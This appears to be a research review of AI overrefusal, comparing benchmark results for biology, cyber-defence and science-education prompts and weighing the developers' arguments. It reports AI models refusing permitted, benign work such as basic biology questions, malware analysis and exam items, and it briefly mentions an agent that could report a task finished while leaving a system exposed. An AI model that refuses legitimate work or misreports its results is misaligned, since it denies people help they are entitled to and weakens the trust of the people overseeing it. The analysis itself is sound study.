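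The instruction to refuse when in doubt raised refusal rates in the three non-Claude models from below 1% in the main test to 31% for DeepSeek R1, 36% for Mistral Large 3 and 87% for Amazon Nova Pro. The published breakdown by level of risk covers only the Claude models, so it is unclear how many of the new refusals were of benign requests. Two products built on Nova Pro could therefore treat the same biologist very differently if only one of them used this instruction.

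Claude's refusal rates hardly changed across the four alternatives. Opus 4.7 refused between 94% and 100% of the prompts, and Sonnet 4.6 refused between 81% and 87%. Both refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all four. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that a filter acts before the model responds.

Sonnet 4.6 refused benign prompts 62% of the time when the user was described as a credentialed scientist, compared with 42% in the main test. The paper treats this as a real effect, but the difference is 12 extra refusals among 60 responses to only 12 prompts, so two or three prompts could account for all of it. These results give no sign that an unverified claim to be a scientist helps an honest user of Claude.

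### Is it right to refuse the dual-use prompts?

The J values in the table count every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though Weidener and colleagues deliberately gave these prompts a legitimate research purpose. For example, a prompt about a protein that binds to a food-poisoning toxin counts as dual-use because the toxin is on a list, but the protein could become part of an antidote or a test for contaminated food. This version of J therefore favors models that refuse by topic. A developer who judged prompts by uplift could reasonably let a model answer many of them, and the model would score poorly as a result.

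Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts in which the user openly tries to make something more harmful and mentions no defensive or medical purpose. Nearly everyone would agree that a model should refuse these. Calculating J with these prompts instead of the dual-use ones changes the ranking a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the openly harmful prompts, so its J rises from 0.132 to 0.922 and it moves from eighth place to second. The J of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super rises from 0.064 to 0.889. The Claude models' scores stay the same because they refused every prompt in both groups. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts, so their low refusal rates elsewhere aren't evidence of good judgement.

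The paper uses the first version of J for its main results, while the project site ranks models by the second. Readers comparing scores need to know which version each one uses, since Grok 4.20 scores 0.787 on one and 0.97 on the other. The second version is easier to defend, but models can also score well on it more easily because they can recognise openly harmful requests from the wording. It is a poor measure of how a model would treat a dangerous request that looks like research.

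Both versions also leave out partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave hedged or incomplete help on 64% of the dual-use prompts, gave full help on 16%, and refused or deflected most of the rest. Some of the partial answers may have been good safe completions, and others full protocols with a warning attached. Weidener and colleagues did not grade the content of the answers, but they say that doing so is their main next step.

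All five authors had some reason to look for overrefusal. They work for a company called Applied Scientific Intelligence, are interested in using models to control automated protein-design systems, and had noticed one provider refusing routine prompts that another answered well. However, they have published the main prompts, the code and the graded results, so anyone who disagrees with their scoring can redo it. They kept the text of the 15 openly harmful prompts private.

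### BioTIER's three levels of risk

*BioTIER*, by Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues for SecureBio (2026), sorts 542 prompts by the information requested. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt needed unanimous approval over three rounds of review. The set has 249 prompts about catastrophic risks, 149 about dual-use research methods (for verified scientists only) and 144 harmless ones. Of the harmless prompts, 84 cover ordinary biology and 60 are close to the boundary, such as general questions about how viruses evolve or the history of biological weapons.

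Marshall and colleagues gave the prompts to 52 models from ten developers between April and June 2026, ten times each. They counted a response as a refusal if it left out the substance of the request, for example by giving a general overview instead of a protocol. A protocol with warnings did not count as a refusal. Refusal rates for the two riskier sets of prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

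The models differed much less on the harmless prompts, and most answered more than 98% of them. Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of dangerous prompts (96.4%), answered the smallest share of harmless ones (76.3%, or 75% in SecureBio's own summary). Opus 4.7 was next lowest at 78.7%. Sonnet 4.6's J on this test, its refusal rate on dangerous prompts minus its refusal rate on harmless ones, is 0.964 − 0.237 = 0.727. Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer dangerous prompts (94.9%) but answered at least 86.3% of the harmless ones, so its J is at least 0.81.

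Most, but not all, of the wrong refusals were on prompts close to dangerous subjects. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 23 of the 60 harmless prompts of this kind (38%) and 10 of the 84 about ordinary biology (12%). Opus 4.7 usually refused 21 of the 60 (35%) and 7 of the 84 (8%). A student would still find it annoying to be refused on one in every eight or twelve ordinary biology questions. Sonnet 4.6 also refused three of the six protein-engineering prompts and Opus 4.7 refused two, which is weak evidence of the problem RefusalBench found.

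Marshall and colleagues also found a cluster of errors on dangerous prompts. Most models answered all 12 prompts on one catastrophic-risk theme, which the paper doesn't name, and even Sonnet 4.6 answered half of them. The models rarely agreed on what to refuse. Only 10 of the 398 riskier prompts were refused by every model at least seven times out of ten.

BioTIER's scoring also depends on a policy choice. It assumes the user is anonymous, so refusal counts as correct for all 149 prompts about dual-use research methods. Vaccine researchers need some of these methods, including standard techniques for engineering viruses and measuring how much virus a sample contains. A developer that cannot verify which users are scientists would have to refuse these requests from everyone to get full marks. Several AI companies helped fund the test, though Marshall and colleagues say the funders had no part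 in writing the prompts or analysing the results.

The original results also suggested that models with freely downloadable weights were far behind, but that has changed. The best of them refused only 47.1% of the riskier prompts, whereas Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports 64.6% for the company's own open-weight model, Beam, which still answered 97.2% of the harmless prompts. Oddly, Beam refused the dual-use research prompts slightly more often than the catastrophic ones (67.3% against 62.9%).

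### Scores that move within weeks

On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test, using the same prompts and grading, on four models they had first tested five to seven weeks earlier. The table shows the percentage of the riskier prompts each model refused.

| Model | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5 | 73.5 |

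SecureBio says these changes happened over the three months in which it finished the test and wrote the paper. The increase of almost 30% that it reports for Gemini is in percentage points. In relative terms, Gemini refused about 62% more of the riskier prompts than before.

Gemini's change almost certainly came from a new filter. None of its refusals came from Google's programming interface in May, but nearly all did in July. The scores of Gemini and the other three models on the harmless prompts each moved by no more than about 2 points. This supports SecureBio's view that a model can become safer without overrefusing more, but it doesn't show that protein designers were unaffected, because only six of the harmless prompts concern protein engineering. Weidener and colleagues tested Gemini in May, so their low figure for its dual-use refusals may well be out of date.

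Scores from different testers may not be comparable. Reflection AI also ran BioTIER on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and it refused 61.3% of the riskier prompts, while Marshall and colleagues had reported 47.1%. That 14-point gap is about as large as GPT-5.5's fall. The weights of a downloadable model don't change, so the gap probably comes from the settings, the hosting or the graders. The changes between May and July are more convincing because the same team graded both runs in the same way.

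LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, saw a similar change when it tested Grok 4.6. The latest available version did much better on the company's refusal test than the versions tested earlier. A scientist can therefore lose or gain a model's help even when the model's name stays the same.

### Why the two tests disagree about overrefusal

The two tests disagree less than their headline results suggest. In RefusalBench, 13 of the 19 models refused 6% or less of the harmless prompts, which is similar to the rates in BioTIER. The disagreement comes from the other six: four Claude models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. BioTIER also covers 52 models, many of them older and more permissive, which makes overrefusal look even rarer. The table compares the percentage of harmless prompts that some of the models in both tests refused in each.

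| Model | RefusalBench | BioTIER |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | about 2 or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | about 2 or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 23.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 2 to 5 |

The test dates explain little of this. Marshall and colleagues tested Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 11 May, the same month as RefusalBench, and scores on harmless prompts barely changed between May and July.

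The kind of request is a better explanation. BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly short and conceptual, while RefusalBench asks for a plan to design something. A model that becomes more cautious as requests become more practical would do well on BioTIER and badly on RefusalBench. Other tests support this. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of two sets of questions that test biology skill, although GPT-5.4 answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless prompts. Wintermute and colleagues gave AI agents realistic research tasks and found refusal rates of 7% to 74% on the routine ones.

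The tests also define "harmless" differently. In BioTIER, experts decided that the information itself was safe for anyone to have. RefusalBench applies a fixed rule to the target, so any task involving an unflagged human protein counts as benign. A cautious developer might deliberately make a model refuse some of these tasks, because someone who learns to design enzymes could apply the same method to a toxin. RefusalBench would count those refusals as errors. However, the same reasoning would justify withholding most of a university course in protein engineering.

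Kimi K2.6 is the hardest case to explain. It refused about 95% of RefusalBench's design tasks, but fewer than 30% of BioTIER's riskier prompts, many of which ask about catastrophic misuse. No sensible policy would be so much stricter about designing a binder for a human protein than about catastrophic misuse. Something in the design prompts, such as their technical format or the accompanying system prompt, may trigger Kimi's refusals. The intermediary service that Weidener and colleagues used to reach the model may also have added its own filter. Running both sets of prompts on the same models, through the same service and on the same day, would separate these explanations.

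## How do models treat people who defend computer systems?

In developers' own tests, current models help with nearly all legitimate security work when they run without outside filters. The filters around the strongest models still block some of this work.

### Why defenders need the language of attack

Security teams often call the defenders the blue team and the people who play the attackers the red team. Much of the blue team's work starts from an attack. To analyse malware, a defender takes the program apart to learn what it does, how it survives a restart and which machines it contacts, then uses those details to remove it and look for it elsewhere. To harden a system, an administrator finds out which known attacks would work on its current settings, then changes the settings so that those attacks fail. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by the engineer techtipsy, adds the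 case of a newly published attack on widely used software. Anyone who runs that software needs to know whether the public demonstration would work against their own service.

InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, explains why Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, considers test attacks essential to defence. A suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice, depend on a rare configuration, or not let an attacker do what the developers fear. A researcher who can't reproduce the attack can hardly tell whether any of this is so, and therefore can't judge how urgent the repair is or whether it worked.

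In biology, the target of a request is some guide to the risk, since a toxin is more worrying than an ordinary human protein. In security, the risk depends heavily on who owns the target, because scanning a network is routine maintenance when a company does it to its own but may be a crime when the network is someone else's.

### Requests from a student competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI measured how often models refuse real defenders. They analysed 2,390 single-message conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

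The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. These three rates average about 12.1%, close to the overall rate, so each model probably handled around a third of the conversations. It is unclear from the paper whether all three received the same prompts.

Campbell and colleagues count every refusal as a mistake because the competition was an approved exercise, but a developer might disagree about some of them. For example, one student wanted to train a team with a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Anthropic now lists password-guessing attacks among the activities that its filter for Claude Fable 5 deliberately blocks for ordinary users, even if their intentions are honest.

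The labels are also rough. A program labelled a response as a refusal if it contained any one of a set of phrases. These included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about a virus might easily contain. Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand, 100 of which the program had labelled as refusals. Their agreement figures imply that they confirmed only 65 of those and found 5 more refusals among the other 100.

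This doesn't make the published refusal rates upper bounds, although Campbell and colleagues conclude that it does. The program flagged half of the checked sample but only 12.2% of the full data, so flagged responses were evidently overrepresented in the sample. If 65% of all flagged responses and 5% of all unflagged ones were real refusals, the true rate would be about 12.3%, almost the same as the published one. However, the program would have missed more than a third of the real refusals and wrongly counted about as many other responses as refusals. The overall rate may therefore be about right while the comparisons between types of prompt are less reliable.

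The table shows the refusal rates that the study gives for five types of task.

| Task | What the defender does | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| System hardening | Secures settings against known attacks | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | Works out what a malicious program does | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | Looks for and evaluates weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Incident response | Investigates and repairs a break-in | 18.9% |
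| Log analysis | Searches records of activity for signs of attack | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues sorted the prompts into tasks by keyword and don't report how many fell into each, so a rate of 43.8% could mean 70 refusals in 160 prompts or 7 in 16. The malware figure is also the most likely to include helpful answers that merely warned about something "potentially malicious".

### Attack vocabulary and stated authorisation

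The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained at least one of eleven attack words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. Given these rates and the overall refusal rate, only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts must have contained a listed word. Those prompts account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so nearly nine in ten refusals were of prompts that contained none of the eleven words.

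Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, but they did not match the prompts. A student who writes "exploit" is more likely to want something risky than one who asks how to search a log file, so the models may have reacted to the task rather than the word. But the list also includes "shell" and "dump", which administrators use to mean a command line and a copy of a database. Such harmless uses would tend to make the effect of real attack vocabulary look smaller than it is.

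The models refused more often when students said they had permission, rejecting 21.8% of prompts with a sign of authorisation, such as "blue team" or "authorized", compared with 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that models may have learned that people who try to trick them often claim to have permission. Another possibility is that students explained their role mainly when a request sounded bad, in which case the explanations would have been more common in riskier requests, which models were more likely to refuse anyway.

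The list of authorisation signs is also broad. It includes "our network" and "competition", which a student might use without claiming any authority. The study's highest refusal rate, 50%, is for prompts with both an attack word and a sign of authorisation, but the published percentages imply only about ten such prompts.

A follow-up test is better evidence because it kept the tasks the same. Campbell and colleagues removed the authorisation from the prompts but kept the technical request, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They describe this as rewriting the prompts that models had refused. If they retried only those prompts, chance alone would also have lowered the rate, because some refused prompts could be answered on the second attempt while answered prompts had no second attempt. For chance to explain the whole fall, models would have had to answer about 37% of the refused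 prompts when they were repeated unchanged. Other researchers repeated refused harmless prompts four times with three 2026 models, and none of the models answered more than 15% of them even once. Authorisation language therefore probably caused some refusals, though the one rewritten prompt in the paper also changes the user's stated purpose.

There is no such test for attack vocabulary. The paper's appendix introduces one, but the rewriting instruction given there removes signs of authorisation and keeps the attack words.

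### What predicted a refusal

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used the attack words and signs of authorisation together reached only 0.572. One that used the type of task reached 0.569, and one that used which model had responded reached 0.623. A classifier that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the overall meaning of a text, reached 0.827.

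Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning, rather than simply reacting to forbidden words. This is plausible, but the listed attack words were unlikely to predict refusals well because they appear in only about one prompt in 20. Even if the models had refused every one of those prompts and treated the others exactly as they did, the attack words would have reached an AUC of only about 0.66. Embeddings also reflect a prompt's vocabulary, including many security terms that are not on the list, so we can't use their high score to fully separate the effect of meaning from that of wording.

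The embeddings also give a rough measure of how consistent the models were. On average, the models refused 32.7% of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of those closest to an answered one. Students who sent the prompts most similar to a refused one therefore got an answer about two-thirds of the time, though some of them were probably using a different model.

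### Results for 2026 models

The competition results describe models that are now about two years old. The main source for newer models is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. In one test, a coding agent received 61 malicious security prompts and 61 that it should help with, such as checking a website for weaknesses or interpreting the results of a security test. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times. The last column of the table gives Youden's J, counting every failure to help as a refusal.

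| Model | Helped with permitted requests | Refused malicious requests | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% | 0.897 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% | 0.887 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% | 0.833 |

A failure rate between 0.3% and 3.1% is far below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 19.5% in the competition. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Anthropic chose the prompts and graded its own models. The test is also small. Mythos 5.1 failed about 10 of 610 runs, the same number it would fail if it declined a single prompt every time.

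The trade-off between the two kinds of error remains. Opus 5 was the most helpful model in the table and also the least likely to refuse malicious requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports the same combination of the highest rate of help with permitted security tasks and the lowest rate of refusing malicious ones among the models compared. Sonnet 5 had moved in the opposite direction in June, when Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

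These tests left out the extra safeguards that ordinary users encounter. When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again in July, it published a list of what its security filter should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding malware from detection | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block for ordinary users |
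| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Malware analysis, incident response, repairing known flaws | Allow |

In its stated policy, Anthropic agrees with Campbell and colleagues about most of the students' work. It classes hardening, malware analysis and incident response as benign, so refusing to help with them is an error by the company's own standard. Anthropic also says such errors will happen, because a request has to look very clearly safe to get past the filter.

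Anthropic has since relaxed some of this. In July, it allowed all users of Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, and in September it extended this to Fable 5.1. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches its users, because attackers often have nothing else to work from. Many defenders don't have the source code either. A hospital rarely gets it with the software it buys, and malware almost never comes with it. Anthropic permits malware analysis, but a filter could easily confuse it with an attacker's search for flaws in a commercial program, because both begin in much the same way.

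Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's, but still more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that the security safeguards also affected tasks that had nothing to do with security. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Anthropic attributes the gap to those safeguards. Blocked requests usually go to an older model, Opus 4.8, which can presumably still complete some of the test's tasks, so the filter probably intervened in more than 5.1% of them.

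Users' accounts are consistent with this, although they can't show how common the problem is. The engineer behind techtipsy asked Claude Code to suggest easy security improvements to a product they were working on. The model found a simple oversight, but the safeguards then stopped work on the one-line fix. Anthropic lists repairing a simple flaw as benign. InternetUA reports complaints from professionals that the same request may get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal on different days, even after a company has verified who they are. Random variation or an unannounced filter change could cause this.

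### Who bears the cost?

Critics argue that refusals mostly burden the people they should protect. Writing for Talos, Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictive models slow down teams responding to an attack, while the attackers work without constraints. Campbell and colleagues expect the problem to grow as defence becomes automated. A person can rephrase a refused request or do the work by hand, but an automated agent might leave a system exposed and still report that it had finished.

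Some defenders have moved to models they can run themselves. Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, told InternetUA that the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards open Chinese models. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, said his company looks for flaws and develops exploits on local systems. Refusals are only part of Crowdfense's reason. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so a company that deals in such flaws would want to keep the work in-house even if commercial models never refused.

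Developers reply that they can't check a claim of authorisation from text. Anthropic distinguishes a legitimate penetration test from a break-in by asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The company therefore blocks this work for the general public but, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, lets organisations apply for verified access. It also reports as a weakness that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5. Campbell and colleagues instead consider it a failure when models don't accept such claims.

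A rough calculation partly supports both sides. About 130 of the students' 2,390 prompts, or 5.6%, contained a sign of authorisation. Suppose that half of all attackers claim to have permission. A claim then multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 0.5 ÷ 0.056, or about 9, so a model would be right not to count it in the user's favour. But if one security request in 10,000 is malicious overall, the chance that a user who makes the claim is an attacker is still only about 9 in 10,000. A model that refused people for making the claim would almost always be wrong.

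Developers can also point to rising misuse. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Only three weeks earlier, when the agency warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months, experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

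According to the NCSC, attackers combined software built for red teams with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. This supports both sides of the debate. As critics point out, a commercial model's refusals do not stop someone who runs an open model. But resellers may be selling access to the same commercial models that defenders use, and refusals by those models could still hinder attackers. The agency did not say how many attacks came from each source.

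It did say that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Anthropic tries to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but the current rise in attacks doesn't depend on such flaws. The company is concerned about what could come next. In a test on known Firefox flaws, with some of the browser's protections absent, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98% of attempts, compared with 52% for Opus 5. If cheap open models perform far worse, refusing to develop exploits for anonymous users could prevent real harm.

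Defenders may lag behind for other reasons too. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little when an automated tool makes a mistake, but a defender's tool could take a hospital's records offline. A model that never refused would not remove that risk. The case against refusals is much stronger for hardening, patching and malware analysis, where answers mostly help the person protecting the system and even Anthropic does not intend its models to refuse.

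## What does overrefusal do to science teaching and learning?

Nobody appears to have published a study of how refusals affect science classes. The closest evidence comes from exam questions and routine exercises. In mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 refused many of these, while most other leading models refused almost none.

Some courses are more exposed to overrefusal than others because their ordinary coursework covers dangerous material. Toxicology students learn how poisons work and at what dose, and pharmacology students learn many of the same mechanisms to understand medicines. Microbiology students have to learn how pathogens spread and how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Organic chemistry students plan how to make molecules, some of which closely resemble controlled drugs. Nuclear engineering courses begin with fission and enrichment, and students in a security course may have to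 break into a practice system.

For security, the college cyber-defence competition provides at least some evidence: 2024 models refused about 12% of students' own requests there. However, competitors need different kinds of help than students in a first course do.

### Exam questions

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Fable 5, two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 on several standard medical tests. Unlike most such studies, it counts refusals separately from wrong answers.

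| Test | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 | Highest refusal rate among the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% | 0% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| RareBench (diagnosis of rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% | 0% |

Most of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused were on basic science. Step 1 of the US licensing exam, which covers preclinical subjects, accounts for 92.3% of the refused questions but only 45.1% of the answered ones. These figures imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions (205 of 679) and about 3% of the rest (17 of 594). A student revising physiology or pharmacology would therefore have been refused about ten times as often as one practising the exam's clinical cases.

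Fable 5 got 96.6% right of the MedQA questions it answered, so it evidently knew the material. Each PubMedQA prompt included the research abstract needed to answer it, so the user already had the information and a refusal prevented practically no uplift.

The refused RareBench cases included phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder that medical students routinely learn about. Okonkwo and colleagues also tried a plainer prompt on the 1,115 refused cases, and Fable 5 answered 104 (9.3%). They ran each prompt only once, so some of those 104 answers may be due to chance. Of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder, Fable 5 answered two and refused one.

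A student using Anthropic's own app would have fared better. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that the app passed blocked questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, whereas software connected directly to Fable 5 got a refusal unless its developer had turned on this fallback. Okonkwo and colleagues used a direct connection. Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% on MedQA, and their figures imply that it correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 questions that Fable 5 refused. A student using the app would therefore have lost little, but one using another company's tutoring software might have got no answer.

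The same article reports a larger effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. So on nearly 38% of the questions, Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8, an older model, answered correctly.

These results predate August 2026, when Anthropic narrowed its biology filter and said users should find it easier to learn about biology "in an educational context". If the reported 85% cut in blocked requests applied equally to MedQA, the refusal rate would fall from 17.4% to about 2.6%. Anthropic measured the cut across its products, so it could easily be larger or smaller for exam questions.

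### Routine chemistry questions

ChemAbacus, another part of the August 2026 chemistry tests by Wang and colleagues, is closer to a homework sheet. Each of its 800 questions gives one molecule's structure and asks about a basic property, such as its molecular weight, how many rings it has, or which groups of atoms it contains, and none asks how to make anything.

Fable 5 refused 38 of the questions (4.8%) at low reasoning effort, 60 (7.5%) at medium and 75 (9.4%) at high. A student who chose high effort instead of low would therefore be about twice as likely to be refused. Wang and colleagues give no refusal counts for the other 12 models. Most of Fable 5's refusals concerned biological molecules, but only 160 of the questions were about biologics (medicines such as proteins). At high effort, it therefore probably refused at least 23% of those questions and a much smaller share of the questions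 about ordinary small molecules.

Refusal rates like these can disrupt a study session even though most questions get an answer. A student who asks 20 questions, each with a 9.4% chance of refusal, has about an 86% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.906²⁰). At 4.8%, the chance is still about 63%. In practice, refusals would cluster by topic, so a student working only on small molecules might see none, while a class on protein drugs could see several.

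### Health questions

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report much higher refusal rates in *Health-ORSC-Bench*. They had a model rewrite 2,306 harmful health requests as harmless ones that still sounded alarming, and kept 31,920 of the results. The table gives the percentage refused in the hardest set, which has about 1,000 prompts.

| Model | Biological or chemical harm | Drug abuse | All seven categories |
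|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.5 | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 83.5 | 53.3 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.7 | 29.3 | 46.9 |
| Qwen-Max | 0 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

These rates are a poor guide to how often a student would be refused. The hardest set includes only prompts that at least 10 of the 30 tested models had refused, so many of those models were bound to have high refusal rates. GPT-5 refused two-thirds of these prompts but none of the 1,273 MedQA questions.

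The prompts are also probably not all harmless. Seven AI filters checked the rewritten versions, and a prompt stayed in if four passed it. Human reviewers checked only a sample of the original requests, to see whether each was in the right category. One published example asks for a way of "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story", which seems to mean making skin images support a false diagnosis. The 15 models that refused it may well have been right.

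*HealMed* (2026) used more ordinary medical questions, 400 in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini refused less than 0.1%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o refused no questions in English but refused 2% in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, so students who work in less widely supported languages may fare slightly worse. The test counted a response as a refusal only if it gave no useful information, so evasive partial answers were not counted.

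### What users have reported

Models have reportedly refused some very basic science questions, though individual accounts aren't enough to tell how common this is. The Verge tested Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese report on that test, the model declined to describe a cell membrane or explain mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, hay fever or antibiotic resistance. Opus 4.8 answered almost all of these questions in its place. Fable 5 itself explained nuclear fission and fusion and described TNT in general terms, so a physics class would have met fewer refusals on launch day than a class studying cells.

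Bede Constantinides, who works on microbial genomics, describes a similar contrast in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a September blog post. In a single week, a Claude Opus model refused test prompts about the structure of DNA and the definition of a k-mer, yet freely discussed the genomics of viruses that cause disease. A k-mer is a stretch of genetic sequence of fixed length *k*, and courses on analysing DNA by computer introduce the term early. This is one person's experience, apparently with an older model, and the post doesn't say how often Constantinides repeated the prompts. The example is still striking because the refused questions were much safer than the answered ones.

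Constantinides says that things have improved since, but that Opus 5.5 seems a step backwards. It refused a question about how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps remove human cells from clinical samples. Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered it.

### What education researchers have studied

Research on AI in science teaching has mostly concerned wrong answers. *Guiding student use of generative AI in undergraduate pharmacology*, a July 2026 review, lists problems such as invented references and inaccurate or incomplete information about medicines. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which covers China's licensing exam for pharmacists, reports weak chemistry and made-up drug names and doses. Chemistry teachers also worry about faulty reasoning, according to *AI can be useful in certain tasks*, an article from the Royal Society of Chemistry.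 Refusals may be a smaller problem than errors in these subjects, or researchers may not have counted them. Okonkwo and colleagues show how easily a study can miss refusals, since a test that counted them as wrong answers would have made Fable 5 look worse at medicine than its predecessors.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) examines how people experience refusals, but in mental health support, where a refusal may hurt someone in distress. A chemistry student is more likely to be annoyed or confused.

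Teachers also want some refusals. In *Relying on LLMs* (2026), a study of computer science education, five instructors argued that models should by default question students instead of solving their programming quizzes. Android Authority's *OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT* (2026) describes a version for teenagers that blocks homework shortcuts. Withholding a solution so that a student will work it out is quite different from treating the subject as dangerous, so a classroom study would need to count the two separately.

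### The costs to a learner

Most obviously, overrefusal interrupts work. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) says that some users' sessions with Fable 5 stopped partway through a task after harmless requests. If this happens during a teacher's demonstration, the whole class has to wait. Trying the questions the day before can't fully prevent this, because the model may respond differently in class.

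A refusal can also withhold safety information. Someone new to a laboratory needs to know which chemicals to keep apart and what the first signs of poisoning are, but questions about either use words associated with harm. Zhang and colleagues reasonably warn that people who meet repeated refusals on health questions may turn to less reliable sources, though they did not test this.

Beginners have more trouble than experts in dealing with a mistaken refusal. A working biologist knows that a question about DNA structure is harmless and can explain what the answer is for. A first-year student may not know the technical terms, and may conclude that the question was improper. Expertise does not always help, though, since more than 90% of the refused RareBench cases were still refused under the second prompt.

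Some users respond by changing models. In the saponin test, Constantinides' colleague Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, graded the answers. Two of the open models scored 85%, above Opus 5's 75%, and one of those answers cost five cents. The test had only one question, which Quick also wrote. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes a similar response among software developers, quoting the founder of a company that routes requests between models as saying that customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safeguards.

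No one seems to have measured whether students do the same. An instructor in *Relying on LLMs* predicted that students who don't intend to learn "will simply switch to LLMs that provide answers". A mistaken safety refusal gives conscientious students a reason to switch too. They may end up using a model that also answers dangerous requests, as DeepSeek V4 Flash did for nearly every hazardous molecule in the chemistry tests. This makes little difference to an honest student, but a developer who drives such users away also loses the chance to notice the few dishonest ones.

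### How serious is the problem?

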